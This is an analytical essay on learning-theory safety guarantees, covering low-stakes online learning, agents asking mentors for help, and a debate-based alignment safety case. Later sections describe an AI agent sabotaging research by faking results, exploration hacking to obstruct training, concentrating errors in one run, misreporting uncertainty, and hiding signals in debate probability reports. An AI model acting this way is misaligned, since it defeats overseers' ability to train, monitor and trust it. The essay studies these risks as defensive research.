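Plateaus also occur in algorithms without artificial padding. Pestov's rule and the procedure of Bousquet and colleagues both leave their output unchanged for long stretches. Following the exact gradient of performance in small enough steps never makes a policy worse, but Kakade and Langford give a two-state example in which this method stalls. As the agent improves its behaviour in one state, it visits the other less and less, until its share of time there falls from 20 per cent to about one part in ten million. It then learns almost nothing about that state, and its performance stays nearly flat on a time scale of ten million.

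Requiring strict improvement at every step would not limit how long a bad beginning can last, because the improvements can be arbitrarily small. An agent could pull the better arm with a probability that starts at zero and rises by 10⁻¹² per step. After a million steps, that probability is still only one in a million. A minimum gain per update does limit the number of updates, because performance is bounded above. Kakade and Langford use this argument to derive their bound of 72R²/ε² updates. But a minimum gain amounts to a rate of improvement, and it limits the number of steps only if each update takes a limited number of steps.

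*Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity* (2019) also defines a weaker property, in which a learner is monotone only from some sample size N onward. If nobody knows N, this is again a limit guarantee.

Monotone improvement guarantees that performance never falls below that of the first policy. If that policy earns 1/3 per step, later policies are guaranteed to earn at least 1/3. Methods that start from a known baseline are more useful because the minimum they guarantee is acceptable. The evidence that the baseline is acceptable has to come from elsewhere, such as years of use or a trusted mentor.

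### What a floor on the average leaves out

Most of these guarantees concern expected performance, which can improve while single runs get worse. Suppose 10 per cent of items have label 1 and the rest have label 0, and a learner gives every item the majority label among its examples. Its expected error falls from 18 per cent with one example to 12.2 per cent with three. But in about one run in 110, the first example has label 0 and the next two have label 1. In those runs the learner switches from always answering 0 to always answering 1, and its error rises from 10 to 90 per cent.

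If a classifier has a test error of 5 per cent today, a guarantee about the average over all possible training sets does not imply that this classifier will do as well after its next update. *Making Learners (More) Monotone* (2019) says that monotonicity of individual learning curves is more relevant in practice. It presents a method that achieves this with high probability by replacing a classifier only if a statistical test on separate data shows that the new one is significantly better. The review *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) notes that learners modified this way may learn more slowly.

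A floor on expected reward can also allow a policy that sometimes fails completely. If the baseline always scores 0.5, a policy that scores 0.6 in nine runs out of ten and 0 in the tenth is above the floor, because it averages 0.54. Given enough data, it would pass Thomas and colleagues' test.

In a bandit, an arm that carries a risk of rare disaster can even add to the budget. An arm that gives a reward of 1 on 999 pulls out of 1,000 and −100 on the remaining one has an average reward of about 0.9, above the default's 0.5. Wu and colleagues exclude such arms by assuming that average rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the noise around them rarely takes extreme values. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the floor to the rewards the agent actually receives in each run. Under that floor, an agent that knew the arm could give −100 would have to pull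 the default about 2,000 times before trying the arm once.

Saving up reward does not protect an agent against a trap. These bandit methods all assume that the default stays as good as it was. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that in environments with states, departing from the baseline may lead to a state from which even the baseline policy has trouble recovering. Suppose an agent with a budget of 45,000 tries a new lever and breaks the machine, so that no lever ever gives reward again. The agent's total reward still stays above the floor for about another 100,000 steps.

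## Limiting what a single step can cost

If no single step can cause a loss greater than D, then N bad steps cause a total loss of at most ND, even when nobody can predict N. A lower bound on the agent's total reward does not limit the loss from each step in this way. Designers can limit it by restricting the agent to decisions that can't do much harm, or by giving the agent someone to ask before it takes a step that might.

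### Low-stakes decisions

Christiano told Dai that developers generally can't get corrective data on catastrophic failures, but he has also defined a setting without this problem. He calls a situation *low-stakes* if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

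The formal version compares the system with an aligned model, meaning one that acts as people want it to. It uses three quantities:

- ρ is the most that one decision can cost, assuming that an aligned model makes all later decisions.
- k is the delay before retraining, counted in decisions. Developers can train on the data up to decision t in time for decision t + k.
- T is the total number of decisions.

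The goal is a total loss of at most order ρk√T.

Suppose a program places a million orders for a company, and a wrong order costs at most $10 to fix. If retraining takes effect after a delay of 100 orders, the bound ρk√T is 10 × 100 × 1,000, or $1 million (taking the unstated constant as 1). Halving the delay halves the bound to $500,000. With a delay of 1,000 orders, the bound is $10 million, which is what the company would lose if every order were wrong, so the bound is informative only if k is smaller than √T.

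The bound still allows a bad beginning. If it holds at every T, then N wrong orders in a row from the start cost ρN, which must not exceed ρk√N, so N can be as large as k². With a delay of 100, that allows 10,000 wrong orders, but they cost only $100,000.

Now suppose that one of the million orders could bankrupt the company, which is worth $50 million. Because ρ has to cover the worst possible decision, it rises to $50 million, and the bound with a delay of 100 rises to $5 trillion. Even if faster retraining cuts the delay to k = 1, the bound is still $50 billion, a thousand times what the company is worth.

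### Why online training might be enough

Christiano argues that in a low-stakes setting, developers who keep retraining the system on the decisions that come up mainly need a good training objective. Let U_t(y) be the expected utility if the system outputs y at step t and an aligned model makes every later decision. Suppose first that developers can compute U_t and that k = 1.

Take a run of three orders. If an aligned model placed all of them, the company would end up with $100. If the system placed the first and an aligned model the other two, it would have $97. With the system placing two orders it would still have $97, and with the system placing all three, $92. The total loss of $8 is the sum of the losses from the separate orders, which are $3, $0 and $5. In general,

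$$\text{total loss}=\sum_{t}\big(U_t(y^{*}_t)-U_t(y_t)\big),$$

where y is the system's output and y* is the aligned model's. The sum works out this way because letting an aligned model take over after step t is the same as letting it choose at step t + 1 and ever after.

Each term compares two outputs for an input that actually occurred and includes all the later consequences of the choice. The term for a decision that leads into a trap therefore includes the full resulting loss, whereas the forward-looking error V* − V drops to zero once the agent is stuck.

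This sum is a form of regret. Gradient descent adjusts a model's parameters a little after each decision, in the direction that would have reduced the loss. If the loss is a convex function of the parameters and the aligned model stays the same, gradient descent keeps the regret within order ρ√T. When the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it and little regret builds up during the adjustment, so developers don't have to anticipate the difficult cases.

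Neural network loss functions are not convex. Even with one parameter, a loss can have one valley with a minimum of 0 and another with a minimum of 0.1. Gradient descent with small steps can settle in the second valley and lose 0.1 per decision forever. Christiano concedes that the proof fails here, but expects a similar bound relative to the best model that training can find. Poor optimisation hurts aligned and unaligned models alike, and a satisfactory alignment method already needs an explanation of why the aligned model isn't much harder to find. Christiano considers the known experiments broadly consistent with this view, and is prepared to revise it if new experiments are not.

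That is a reasonable expectation for long-run behaviour, but it doesn't supply a constant, so nobody can use it to calculate how long the system might place wrong orders at the start. Developers also can't compute U_t exactly, because the effects of some decisions take years to appear. Christiano therefore settles for a system that does as well as the aligned model in expectation, given what people know, rather than on every possible sequence of events.

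### The case that low stakes exclude

Many people who worry about AI fear a sudden, irreversible act. The low-stakes assumption rules this out by requiring that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from humans. If a system could block its retraining, k would have no upper limit.

Christiano replies that low-stakes decisions can still lead to disaster. Even in a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps over thousands of days, things can get worse one step at a time if people can't understand what their AI systems are doing. Retraining won't help if the objective scores the harmful steps as good. Christiano also divides the alignment problem into two parts, low stakes and catastrophes, and starts with low stakes because that part is easier to define precisely.

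These are good reasons to work on the low-stakes problem, but they don't make a given deployment low-stakes. That depends on spending limits, backups, slow approvals and other safeguards, and someone has to check them before the first decision. (Safety arguments based on AI debate likewise need a setting that tolerates some errors.)

### Risks that multiply

When a single decision can be fatal, an agent may be able to ask for help. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that sees an input at each step and either chooses an action itself or asks a mentor and takes the mentor's action. The payoff of an action is the probability that it avoids catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of completing the whole run without catastrophe. The agent never observes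 the payoffs, because in reality people see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

Because the payoffs multiply, the usual standard for regret is far too weak. A regret of √T over 10,000 steps is 100. If it is spread evenly, each step adds a 1 per cent risk, and the agent survives the whole run with probability 0.99^10,000, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Plaut and colleagues therefore require that, as the run grows longer, both the agent's total added risk compared with the mentor's and the share of steps on which it asks the mentor tend to zero.

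To ask the mentor less often, the agent has to apply old answers to new inputs. *Local generalization* is the assumption that this is fairly safe when the inputs are similar. If the agent faces input x and takes the mentor's action for input x′, its payoff differs from the payoff of the mentor's action for x by at most L times the distance between the two inputs.

Plaut and colleagues proved that, even with this assumption, asking the mentor on a vanishing share of steps is not enough in general. As the run gets longer, the worst-case added risk of any agent that does this tends to 1, even though the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe.

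In their construction for a run of a million steps with L = 1, the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the agent has two actions. The interval is split into 10,000 equal sections, and in each one a coin toss decides which action is perfectly safe. The risk of the other action rises from zero at the section's edges to 1 in 20,000 in its middle. An agent that asks 1,000 questions learns which action is safe in at most 1,000 sections. In the other 9,000 it has to guess, and it guesses wrong on about 450,000 steps. Each wrong guess adds a risk of 1 in 40,000 on average, so the agent's chance of getting through the run is about 1 in 77,000.

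Each step in this example carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000. A low limit on the risk of each step protects an agent only if the number of risky steps is also limited.

### Asking in unfamiliar situations

The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy also belongs to a known class that is not too complex. Plaut and colleagues allow any class with a finite Littlestone dimension. They also allow any class with a finite *VC dimension* if the inputs don't concentrate too heavily in any small region. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The class in the example above is too complex because each section has its own coin toss. With 10,000 sections the VC dimension is 10,000, and it keeps growing because longer runs use more sections.

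With two actions, the algorithm does the following at each step:

1. A standard learner keeps a weight for each policy in a finite approximation of the class and proposes an action. It adjusts the weights only after questions that it asks at random times.
2. The agent looks for an earlier input, within a fixed radius of the current one, for which the mentor chose the proposed action.
3. If it finds one, it takes the action. If not, it asks the mentor.

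The learner limits the number of mistakes, meaning steps where the agent's action differs from the mentor's, and the radius limits the loss from each mistake to L times the radius. On the first step there are no earlier inputs to compare with, so the agent asks the mentor.

The table gives rough sizes for inputs that consist of a single number, with L = 1 and without constants or logarithmic factors.

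| Steps | Mistakes | Most that one mistake adds to the risk | Total added risk | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 32 million |
| 1 trillion | 10,000 | 0.00000001 | 0.0001 | 10 billion |

Longer runs have more mistakes, but the smaller radius makes each one so much less risky that the total risk falls. This total covers every step, so once it is well below 1, an agent that takes large risks at the beginning can't satisfy the bound.

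The rate gets much worse when an input has many features. With n features, the added risk is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) log T. For ten features, even with every other constant equal to 1, this expression falls below 1 only for runs longer than about 4 × 10⁴¹ steps.

The assumption of local generalization is also hard to remove. If any departure from the mentor's action were fatal, the agent would have to make no mistakes at all. Plaut and colleagues proved that no agent can do this in general while asking for help on a vanishing share of steps, even when the class has finite VC dimension and the inputs are well spread out.

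### Earning reward where traps exist

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result on avoiding catastrophe to agents that must also earn reward, in environments with traps and possibly infinitely many states. The agent gets one run with no resets. Its regret is the reward of a mentor who starts separately from the same state, minus its own reward, so if only the agent falls into a trap, its regret includes all the reward it loses as a result.

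The proof treats any change in the probabilities of the agent's next state as if it were a risk of catastrophe. Suppose the agent's mistakes shift these probabilities by 0.01 in total. Then at every step, its probability of being in any given set of states is within 0.01 of the mentor's. Its loss from being in worse states is therefore at most 0.01 per step, whether or not it could ever leave them. Over T steps, this loss is at most T times the total shift.

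The regret and the number of questions are both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to logarithmic factors, where T is the number of steps in the run and n is the number of features in a state. Ignoring those factors and all constants, an agent needs a run of 100 million steps to bring its average regret down to 0.01 when states have one feature, and 10⁴⁴ steps when they have ten. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are barely sublinear when there are many features, and suggest that data collected in advance could improve them.

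The agent must also measure similarity correctly. On an X-ray, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry similar cancer risks. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, however, a suitable measure would place the two spots far apart, which a measure based on size alone doesn't do. The agent doesn't need to know L, but it does need exact distances. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

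The radius depends on T, so the designer has to know how long the agent will run. Plaut and colleagues suggest the standard *doubling trick*, in which the agent plans for some number of steps, then restarts with a plan twice as long, and repeats. This works for ordinary regret, because later periods dilute the early losses, but it works less well for catastrophe, because the agent can't undo a risk it has already run. If the mentor takes no unnecessary risks, the agent's total added risk never falls during a run, so in an endless run it can't tend to zero unless it is zero throughout.

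With one feature, the bounds for all the periods add up to about 6.3 times the bound for the first, again ignoring logarithmic factors. The total is 0.2 if the first plan covers a million steps and 0.006 if it covers a trillion. The designer therefore has to choose at the start how much risk to accept over the agent's entire future.

### An advisor who avoids traps

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, had already proved a regret bound that allows traps, for a finite list of hypotheses with finitely many states and actions. Each hypothesis describes both the environment and an advisor. The agent can delegate any step to the advisor and watch what the advisor does. The advisor must meet two conditions:

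- The advisor never takes an action that lowers the reward attainable in the long run.
- In every state, the advisor has a probability greater than ε of taking an optimal action.

An advisor can meet these conditions and still be poor at the task. For example, someone who pulls levers at random meets them in a bandit, where no lever is a trap. An agent that always delegated to this person would never do well, so Kosoy's agent has to learn to outperform its advisor. The agent of Plaut and colleagues is only guaranteed to perform nearly as well as its mentor.

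Kosoy's agent draws a hypothesis according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it for a fixed number of steps. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action in this state according to every hypothesis still on its list. If so, it acts. Since the advisor never enters a trap, the action is safe as long as the true hypothesis is on the list. If any hypothesis rules the action out, the agent delegates. (A KWIK learner similarly answers only when all surviving hypotheses agree.)

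The agent also drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold. Otherwise, one far-fetched hypothesis could make it delegate forever. It may drop the true hypothesis this way, so the regret bound includes a term for that risk.

The bounds depend on α = 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. If α is 10⁻⁸, the agent looks about 100 million steps ahead. Ignoring constant factors, its regret is α^(1/4), or 1 per cent of the highest possible value, and it delegates α^(−1/4), or 100, steps. A regret of 1 per cent can come from losing all reward for the first million steps and then recovering, or from a 1 per cent chance of entering a trap on the first step and losing everything. The bound therefore allows a long bad beginning, but only if the agent can probably recover from it.

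The constants again delay the point at which the bound becomes useful. With ten hypotheses, four actions, ε = 0.1 and recoverable errors that reduce reward by up to about nine units, Kosoy's formula multiplies α^(1/4) by about 134 times an unspecified constant. If that constant is 1, the bound is informative only for agents that look more than about 300 million steps ahead. The designer must also fix γ in advance, because the algorithm's settings depend on it.

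### Mentee, whose guarantee holds only in the limit

Cohen and colleagues proved that asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated. They then designed Mentee to ask a mentor for help in any computable environment and to leave exploration to that mentor. Mentee starts with a prior over environments and another over the mentor's possible policies. At each step it defers to the mentor with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn, and otherwise takes the action that looks best under its current beliefs.

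Mentee defers less and less because it has only a finite amount to learn. If its priors contain 100 bits of uncertainty, it can expect at most 100 separate stretches of mentoring that yield one bit each.

Cohen and colleagues proved that, given a bounded effective horizon, Mentee's probability of deferring tends to zero with probability 1, as does any shortfall of its value below that of the mentor's policy. Neither result includes a rate of convergence. Mentee may also surpass its mentor.

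Like asymptotic optimality, this guarantee does not account for traps the agent has already entered. The padding argument also applies to it under geometric discounting, provided that the class of mentor policies contains every policy as it stands after a finite history.

Cohen and colleagues state that they offer "no guarantee of the agent's safety on the whole". Mentee explores as safely as its mentor acts, but when it acts on its own beliefs, it may generalise badly and destroy itself. Kosoy's check would reduce this danger, but it relies on a finite set of states in which the agent can learn what the advisor does, and in a general environment the same situation may never recur.

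Mentee outperformed Inq and the other explorers in the grid with traps. It also earned more on average than its mentor, who avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random, and it deferred on only 6.7 ± 2.5 per cent of its steps. This is better evidence about early behaviour than the theorem provides, but the conditions were favourable. The mentor never made a fatal error, and although Mentee considered 15¹⁰⁰ possible mentor policies, it could learn about each cell separately.

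Cohen and colleagues compare this kind of help to parenting. For years, parents try to keep a child's surroundings nearly free of irreversible harm, so that the child may break an arm but not a neck. The child has both low stakes and a mentor while learning which unknown things are too dangerous to try.

### Doing nothing when nobody can help

Some deployed systems may not have a mentor. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) consider an agent whose existing policy works on familiar inputs. At each step, the agent either follows this policy or does nothing, which always gives a reward of 0. Following the policy gives a reward of at most 1, with no lower limit. This reward is positive for one fully familiar input and changes by at most L per unit of distance from it.

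Many standard bandit algorithms start by trying every option once. Liaw and Plaut proved that doing so here can lead to infinite expected regret. This can happen when the inputs are random, their average distance from the familiar one is infinite, and the agent always follows its policy on the first step.

Their own algorithm acts only within ln T of the familiar input. It divides this area into small cells and stops acting in any cell where the data show the policy does harm. For a million steps and L = 1, the distance is 13.8, so no trial has an expected loss above about 14. The agent in effect sets its own ρ, but it gives up any reward the policy could have earned further out.

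The average regret tends to zero for any fixed distribution of independent inputs, but not quickly. With one feature and the other constants equal to 1, the main term of the bound is T^(2/3)(ln T)². An agent that never did anything would have a regret of at most T, and this term exceeds T until about step 24 million.

An unbounded loss also differs from a trap. Liaw and Plaut point out that errors in their model are irreparable only for a fixed T. Losing a million units of reward in one step adds 1 to the average regret over a million steps but only 0.000001 over a trillion, whereas the loss from a trap never averages out.

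Today's language models can follow a similar rule to some extent. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks that involved tools such as web browsers. When a prompt told the models to quit if they could not rule out negative consequences, their average safety score rose by 0.40 and their helpfulness score fell by 0.03, both on a scale from 0 to 3. The experiment did not test whether a general reminder to be careful would have worked as well. An average score also does not limit the harm from the worst single action.

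### Knowing when to ask

All these methods depend on recognising unfamiliar situations, and this can fail even in a video game. In CoinRun, an agent has to reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. The trained agent reached the coin about 95 per cent of the time. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall, because it had learned to go right.

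Plaut and coworkers then let the agent hand over to a mentor when it seemed unable to cope. Using several established detectors of unfamiliar inputs to decide when to ask for help worked no better than asking at random at the start of a level. In one of the two best methods, the agent asked whenever it gave no action a high probability. In the other, it asked with a fixed probability at every step, so it became more likely to get help the longer it went without finishing. Plaut notes that the second method works only because running to the wall does no harm. Help may come too late if pursuing the wrong goal is dangerous.

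A misaligned agent might also recognise an unfamiliar situation and choose not to ask. Plaut accepts that such an agent would probably misreport its uncertainty, and intends the approach as part of training, not as a way to catch misaligned systems after deployment. If designers keep an agent uncertain about its true objective, it has a reason to ask, because it can learn more about that objective from the answers. In the theorems, the agent follows the rule for asking from the first step because the designer writes it into the algorithm, but a trained system has to learn the rule before it meets a decision that could be fatal.

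## What limit guarantees are used for in alignment arguments

Kosoy treats a limit guarantee as a minimum standard, and holds that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm has a *Bayesian regret* that vanishes in the limit for some natural prior. Bayesian regret is how much less discounted reward an agent gets, from the first step onward, than an agent that knew the true environment from the start, averaged over the environments in the prior. Kosoy takes the limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1, so that the agent looks further and further ahead. Few alignment researchers use a limit guarantee to predict how a system will behave early on.

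An agent that enters a trap on its first step and earns nothing afterwards loses all the attainable value, whatever γ is, so it fails this standard even though it counts as asymptotically optimal. An algorithm that fails the standard for a given prior can't have a useful convergence rate for that prior either, because any bound that shrinks to zero would make the regret vanish. A designer can therefore discard the algorithm without working out how long it would take to learn.

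The word "natural" matters because, without it, designers could choose a prior under which any given algorithm succeeds. Every policy is perfect in a world that gives a reward of 1 for following that policy exactly and 0 for any departure from it, and designers could concentrate the prior on that world.

Passing the test doesn't guarantee good behaviour over any fixed number of steps. Suppose an agent can earn at most 1 per step, earns nothing for its first million steps and behaves perfectly afterwards. Its regret is 1 − γ^1,000,000, which is about 0.01 per cent for γ = 1 − 10⁻¹⁰ and tends to zero as γ approaches 1. The designer also has to pick one γ, and a limit doesn't constrain regret at any single value, so an algorithm could behave disastrously for every γ up to 0.999999999999 and still pass.

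Kosoy therefore looks for regret bounds with rates. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* argues that a theory of agents has to determine how fast agents learn as well as which facts they can learn. If an AI system is supposed to learn human values, its designers need to know that it can do so within a practical time. A guarantee that holds only in the limit does not distinguish a system that needs a thousand human judgements from one that needs a trillion. At ten seconds each, a trillion judgements would keep a thousand people busy day and night for about 317 years.

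Participants in an online discussion of *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* considered whether agents that learn human values can have a stronger guarantee than asymptotic safety. One expected PAC-type bounds for Markov decision processes, but probably nothing better than asymptotic optimality in general environments. Another suggested assuming a baseline policy that never strays too far from the optimal path, measured by the time needed to get back to it. When someone objected that getting back is usually impossible in the real world, the reply was that most actions that look reasonable have no irreversible consequences of much importance. Even if that is true, an agent's safety depends on the actions that do have such consequences.

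### Enough data, training time and capacity

The alignment team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses *asymptotic guarantees* as one premise among several in its 2025 research agenda. These are proofs that a system will meet some specification if the process that produces it has enough resources, such as good human data, training time and neural network capacity. The team wants to combine them with evidence that training really converges. It argues that experiments on current models may be too weak to establish safety by themselves, and that full formal verification may be too hard.

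This limit is over resources rather than the agent's own steps, so any finite amount of data, training time and capacity corresponds to the prefix. Suppose a training procedure with such a guarantee is altered so that the resulting system answers every question wrongly unless training lasted at least 10³⁰ steps. The altered procedure has the same guarantee, but nobody could run it long enough to get a system that answers correctly.

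Stopping training too early is in one respect worse than a million bad pulls in a bandit. The bad pulls end if the agent keeps running, but a system whose training has stopped does not improve with use unless developers resume training. However, developers choose when to release a system. If they can tell when training has converged, and the system can do no harm before then, they can avoid harm from the bad beginning by waiting until convergence to release it.

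### The four claims of a safety case

A *safety case* gives the reasons and evidence for believing that a particular system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a report. The developers then reset the data centre.

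They train the agent through *debate*. One model defends an answer, another challenges it, and a human judge or a simulation of one decides who wins the reward. The safety case makes four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither debater could gain much by changing its policy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
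3. With continued training during use, the error rate stays below a slightly larger fraction ε.
4. At an error rate of ε, the agent cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The mathematical guarantee supports claim 2. Older forms of debate were vulnerable to *obfuscated arguments*, in which a dishonest debater splits an easy question into subclaims so hard that neither side can find the flaw, even if both know there is one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol designed to prevent this. A prover offers subclaims, and an estimator gives each one a probability. The prover then has to pick a probability and argue that it is too high or too low. If the prover can't find a bad estimate, the estimator wins.

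Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computation than its opponent. An honest prover can also win if it has an argument that does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. A July 2026 revision corrects the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined this stability condition wrongly.

Claim 2 concerns equilibria, however long they take to reach. The altered training procedure is not a counterexample, because a system that answers everything wrongly after 10²⁹ steps is not in equilibrium. Claim 2 is therefore a better premise than a limit theorem alone, but claim 1 must address how long reaching equilibrium takes.

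Claim 1 requires that suitable debaters exist, that training has settled, and that it has settled in an approximate global equilibrium. To judge whether training has settled, Buhl and colleagues would look for diminishing returns from further training and check that the outputs seem reasonable. Flat returns are weak evidence, since an agent in the password game earns nothing for months before its reward jumps. On reaching equilibrium in a realistic time, they cite a result that certain games can be solved in polynomial time if all the strategies can be listed in a table, but debate between neural networks is not such a game. They also warn that the constants or exponents could be bad, because justifying something a model knows from experience might take a huge tree of arguments.

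The models may also obstruct their own training through *exploration hacking*, which means avoiding certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. For example, if two debaters never used some strong counterargument, training would appear to have converged. One proposed test is to hold a debater fixed, train its opponent further and see whether the debater's reward falls. But if the opponent is also exploration hacking, the reward may not fall. Buhl and colleagues call the lack of robust guarantees against exploration hacking a major gap.

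Claim 3 is about finite times as well. The debates continue while the agent is in use, and developers retrain it at regular intervals. This gives the regret bound for low-stakes decisions with an added term, so it is now of order

$$\rho k\sqrt{T}+\rho\,\varepsilon' T.$$

If ε′ is 0.001 for the company that risks $10 per order and retrains with a delay of 100 orders, the new term adds $10,000 to a bound of $1 million after a million orders. After ten billion orders, each term is $100 million, and the new one is larger from then on. The bound therefore allows an average loss of one cent per order forever, so it does not even guarantee convergence to the behaviour of an aligned system.

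### Choosing where the failures fall

Claim 4 has to hold from the agent's first run. UK AISI points out that standard learning theory treats the failures allowed by any guaranteed success rate of 1 − ε as randomly distributed, but a sufficiently capable system might control where they fall. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every error is as harmful as possible. They argue that effective sabotage takes some number Z of bad actions within one run, and that the agent's error rate is too low to produce that many.

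Suppose a run has 10,000 actions, ε is one in a thousand and Z is 30. The agent makes ten errors per run on average. If the errors are independent, it makes 30 or more in about one run in four million. But an agent that makes 30 errors in every third run and none in the others has the same error rate, and could succeed at sabotage in a third of its runs. The same average also allows one run in a thousand to consist entirely of bad actions. Like a mistake bound, an error rate does not determine when the errors occur, so the run of all bad actions could be the first.

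Resetting the data centre is meant to stop errors from adding up across runs, but it doesn't stop the agent from concentrating them in a single run. Claim 4 therefore needs a limit on the errors in each run.

The proposed check on the final report has a similar weakness. Another version of the model, trained as a checker, debates the report several times, and developers use the report only if it passes every time. If each debate independently had a 1/10 chance of missing a false result, the chance that six debates would all miss it is one in a million. But if the judges share a blind spot that the agent has found, six debates are no more likely than one to catch the false result.

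Buhl and colleagues think it plausible that human judges make fewer errors when an error would be severe, so the remaining errors might not matter much. Researchers could test this, but the equilibrium proof provides no evidence for it. Buhl and colleagues concede that the overall argument is not strong with current techniques, and that claims 3 and 4 fail where a few errors can do great harm. For such settings, they suggest running the debate on candidate actions before the agent takes any of them.

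UK AISI's *Learning Theory* lists several of these gaps among its open problems. They include whether learning theory can detect that a model is stuck at a local minimum, whether there is a learning rate that guarantees debate training converges to an honest equilibrium, and how to restrict what a system can do in the remaining ε of cases.

### Progress and criticism in 2026

Several advances in 2026 concern the debate protocol and its judges. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how many bits of a debate a judge has to inspect. If a circuit with s logic gates can compute the answer, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough, which is 43 bits for a trillion gates. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) also aims to solve hard problems with few questions to a human judge. Such results reduce the work of judging each debate, but they don't limit how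 many debates training requires.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares how accurately a weaker judge can tell whether an answer is correct when given a debate, advice from a single model, or only the answer. The experiments use questions with checkable answers. Debate helped the judge, which supports the idea behind claim 2, at least where people can check the answers.

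Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a correct verdict may still leave a debater considerable freedom. They study an earlier protocol in which a debater reports the probability of each step in a computation. When the opponent disputes a report, the judge rejects it only if it is off by more than a set tolerance, which is 1/600 for a computation whose sensitivity constant is 1.

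A debater could therefore shift its reports by 0.001, up to signal "yes" to some hidden question and down to signal "no". One toss of a coin whose chance of heads is shifted from 0.5 by this amount reveals almost nothing about the signal, but someone who counts the heads in a million tosses can identify it with about 98 per cent accuracy. Holland and colleagues show that the information a debater reveals in this way can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose checking for discrepancies that persist across rounds, which reduces how much a debater can reveal but gives the judge more work.

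In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make another criticism, based on safety engineering. They object that safety cases for AI concentrate on whether a finished system is safe to deploy. In established industries, a safety case covers a system's whole life, from the start of development to decommissioning. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not because planes don't crash in tests.

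This criticism applies to the finite period before convergence. The debate safety case assumes an agent that has already reached equilibrium and doesn't address what a half-trained agent might do. Developers would need a separate argument that the training environment can contain the agent from the first training step.

### Logical induction as an ideal

Garrabrant and colleagues state that the properties of logical induction hold only in the limit or asymptotically, "with poor convergence bounds", and call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

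Even without a convergence rate, the theorem establishes that a single computable method can have all these properties at once. This was not obvious in advance. In 2013, Hutter and coworkers proposed another way to assign probabilities to logical sentences, and Sawin and Demski showed the same year that it has no computable approximation. Padding cannot weaken this existence result, because a logical inductor with a ruined first million days is still computable and has the same limit.

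Real systems will need heuristics and approximations, and Garrabrant and colleagues also hope that scientists can make these reliable more easily by relating them to an algorithm that behaves well in principle. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* similarly argues that theory is useful even without calculation, as concepts such as heat and work help an engine designer to reason. However, a logical inductor's early probabilities may be arbitrarily bad, so an approximation does not gain useful early behaviour from its relation to one.

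Ideas can carry over even when their guarantees don't, as in Appel and Kosoy's prediction market, which has an explicit error bound. Kosoy also wants agents to choose which computations to run. A logical inductor instead learns from a fixed sequence of theorems and can't select the one it needs next. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls learning from a fixed sequence astronomically inefficient.
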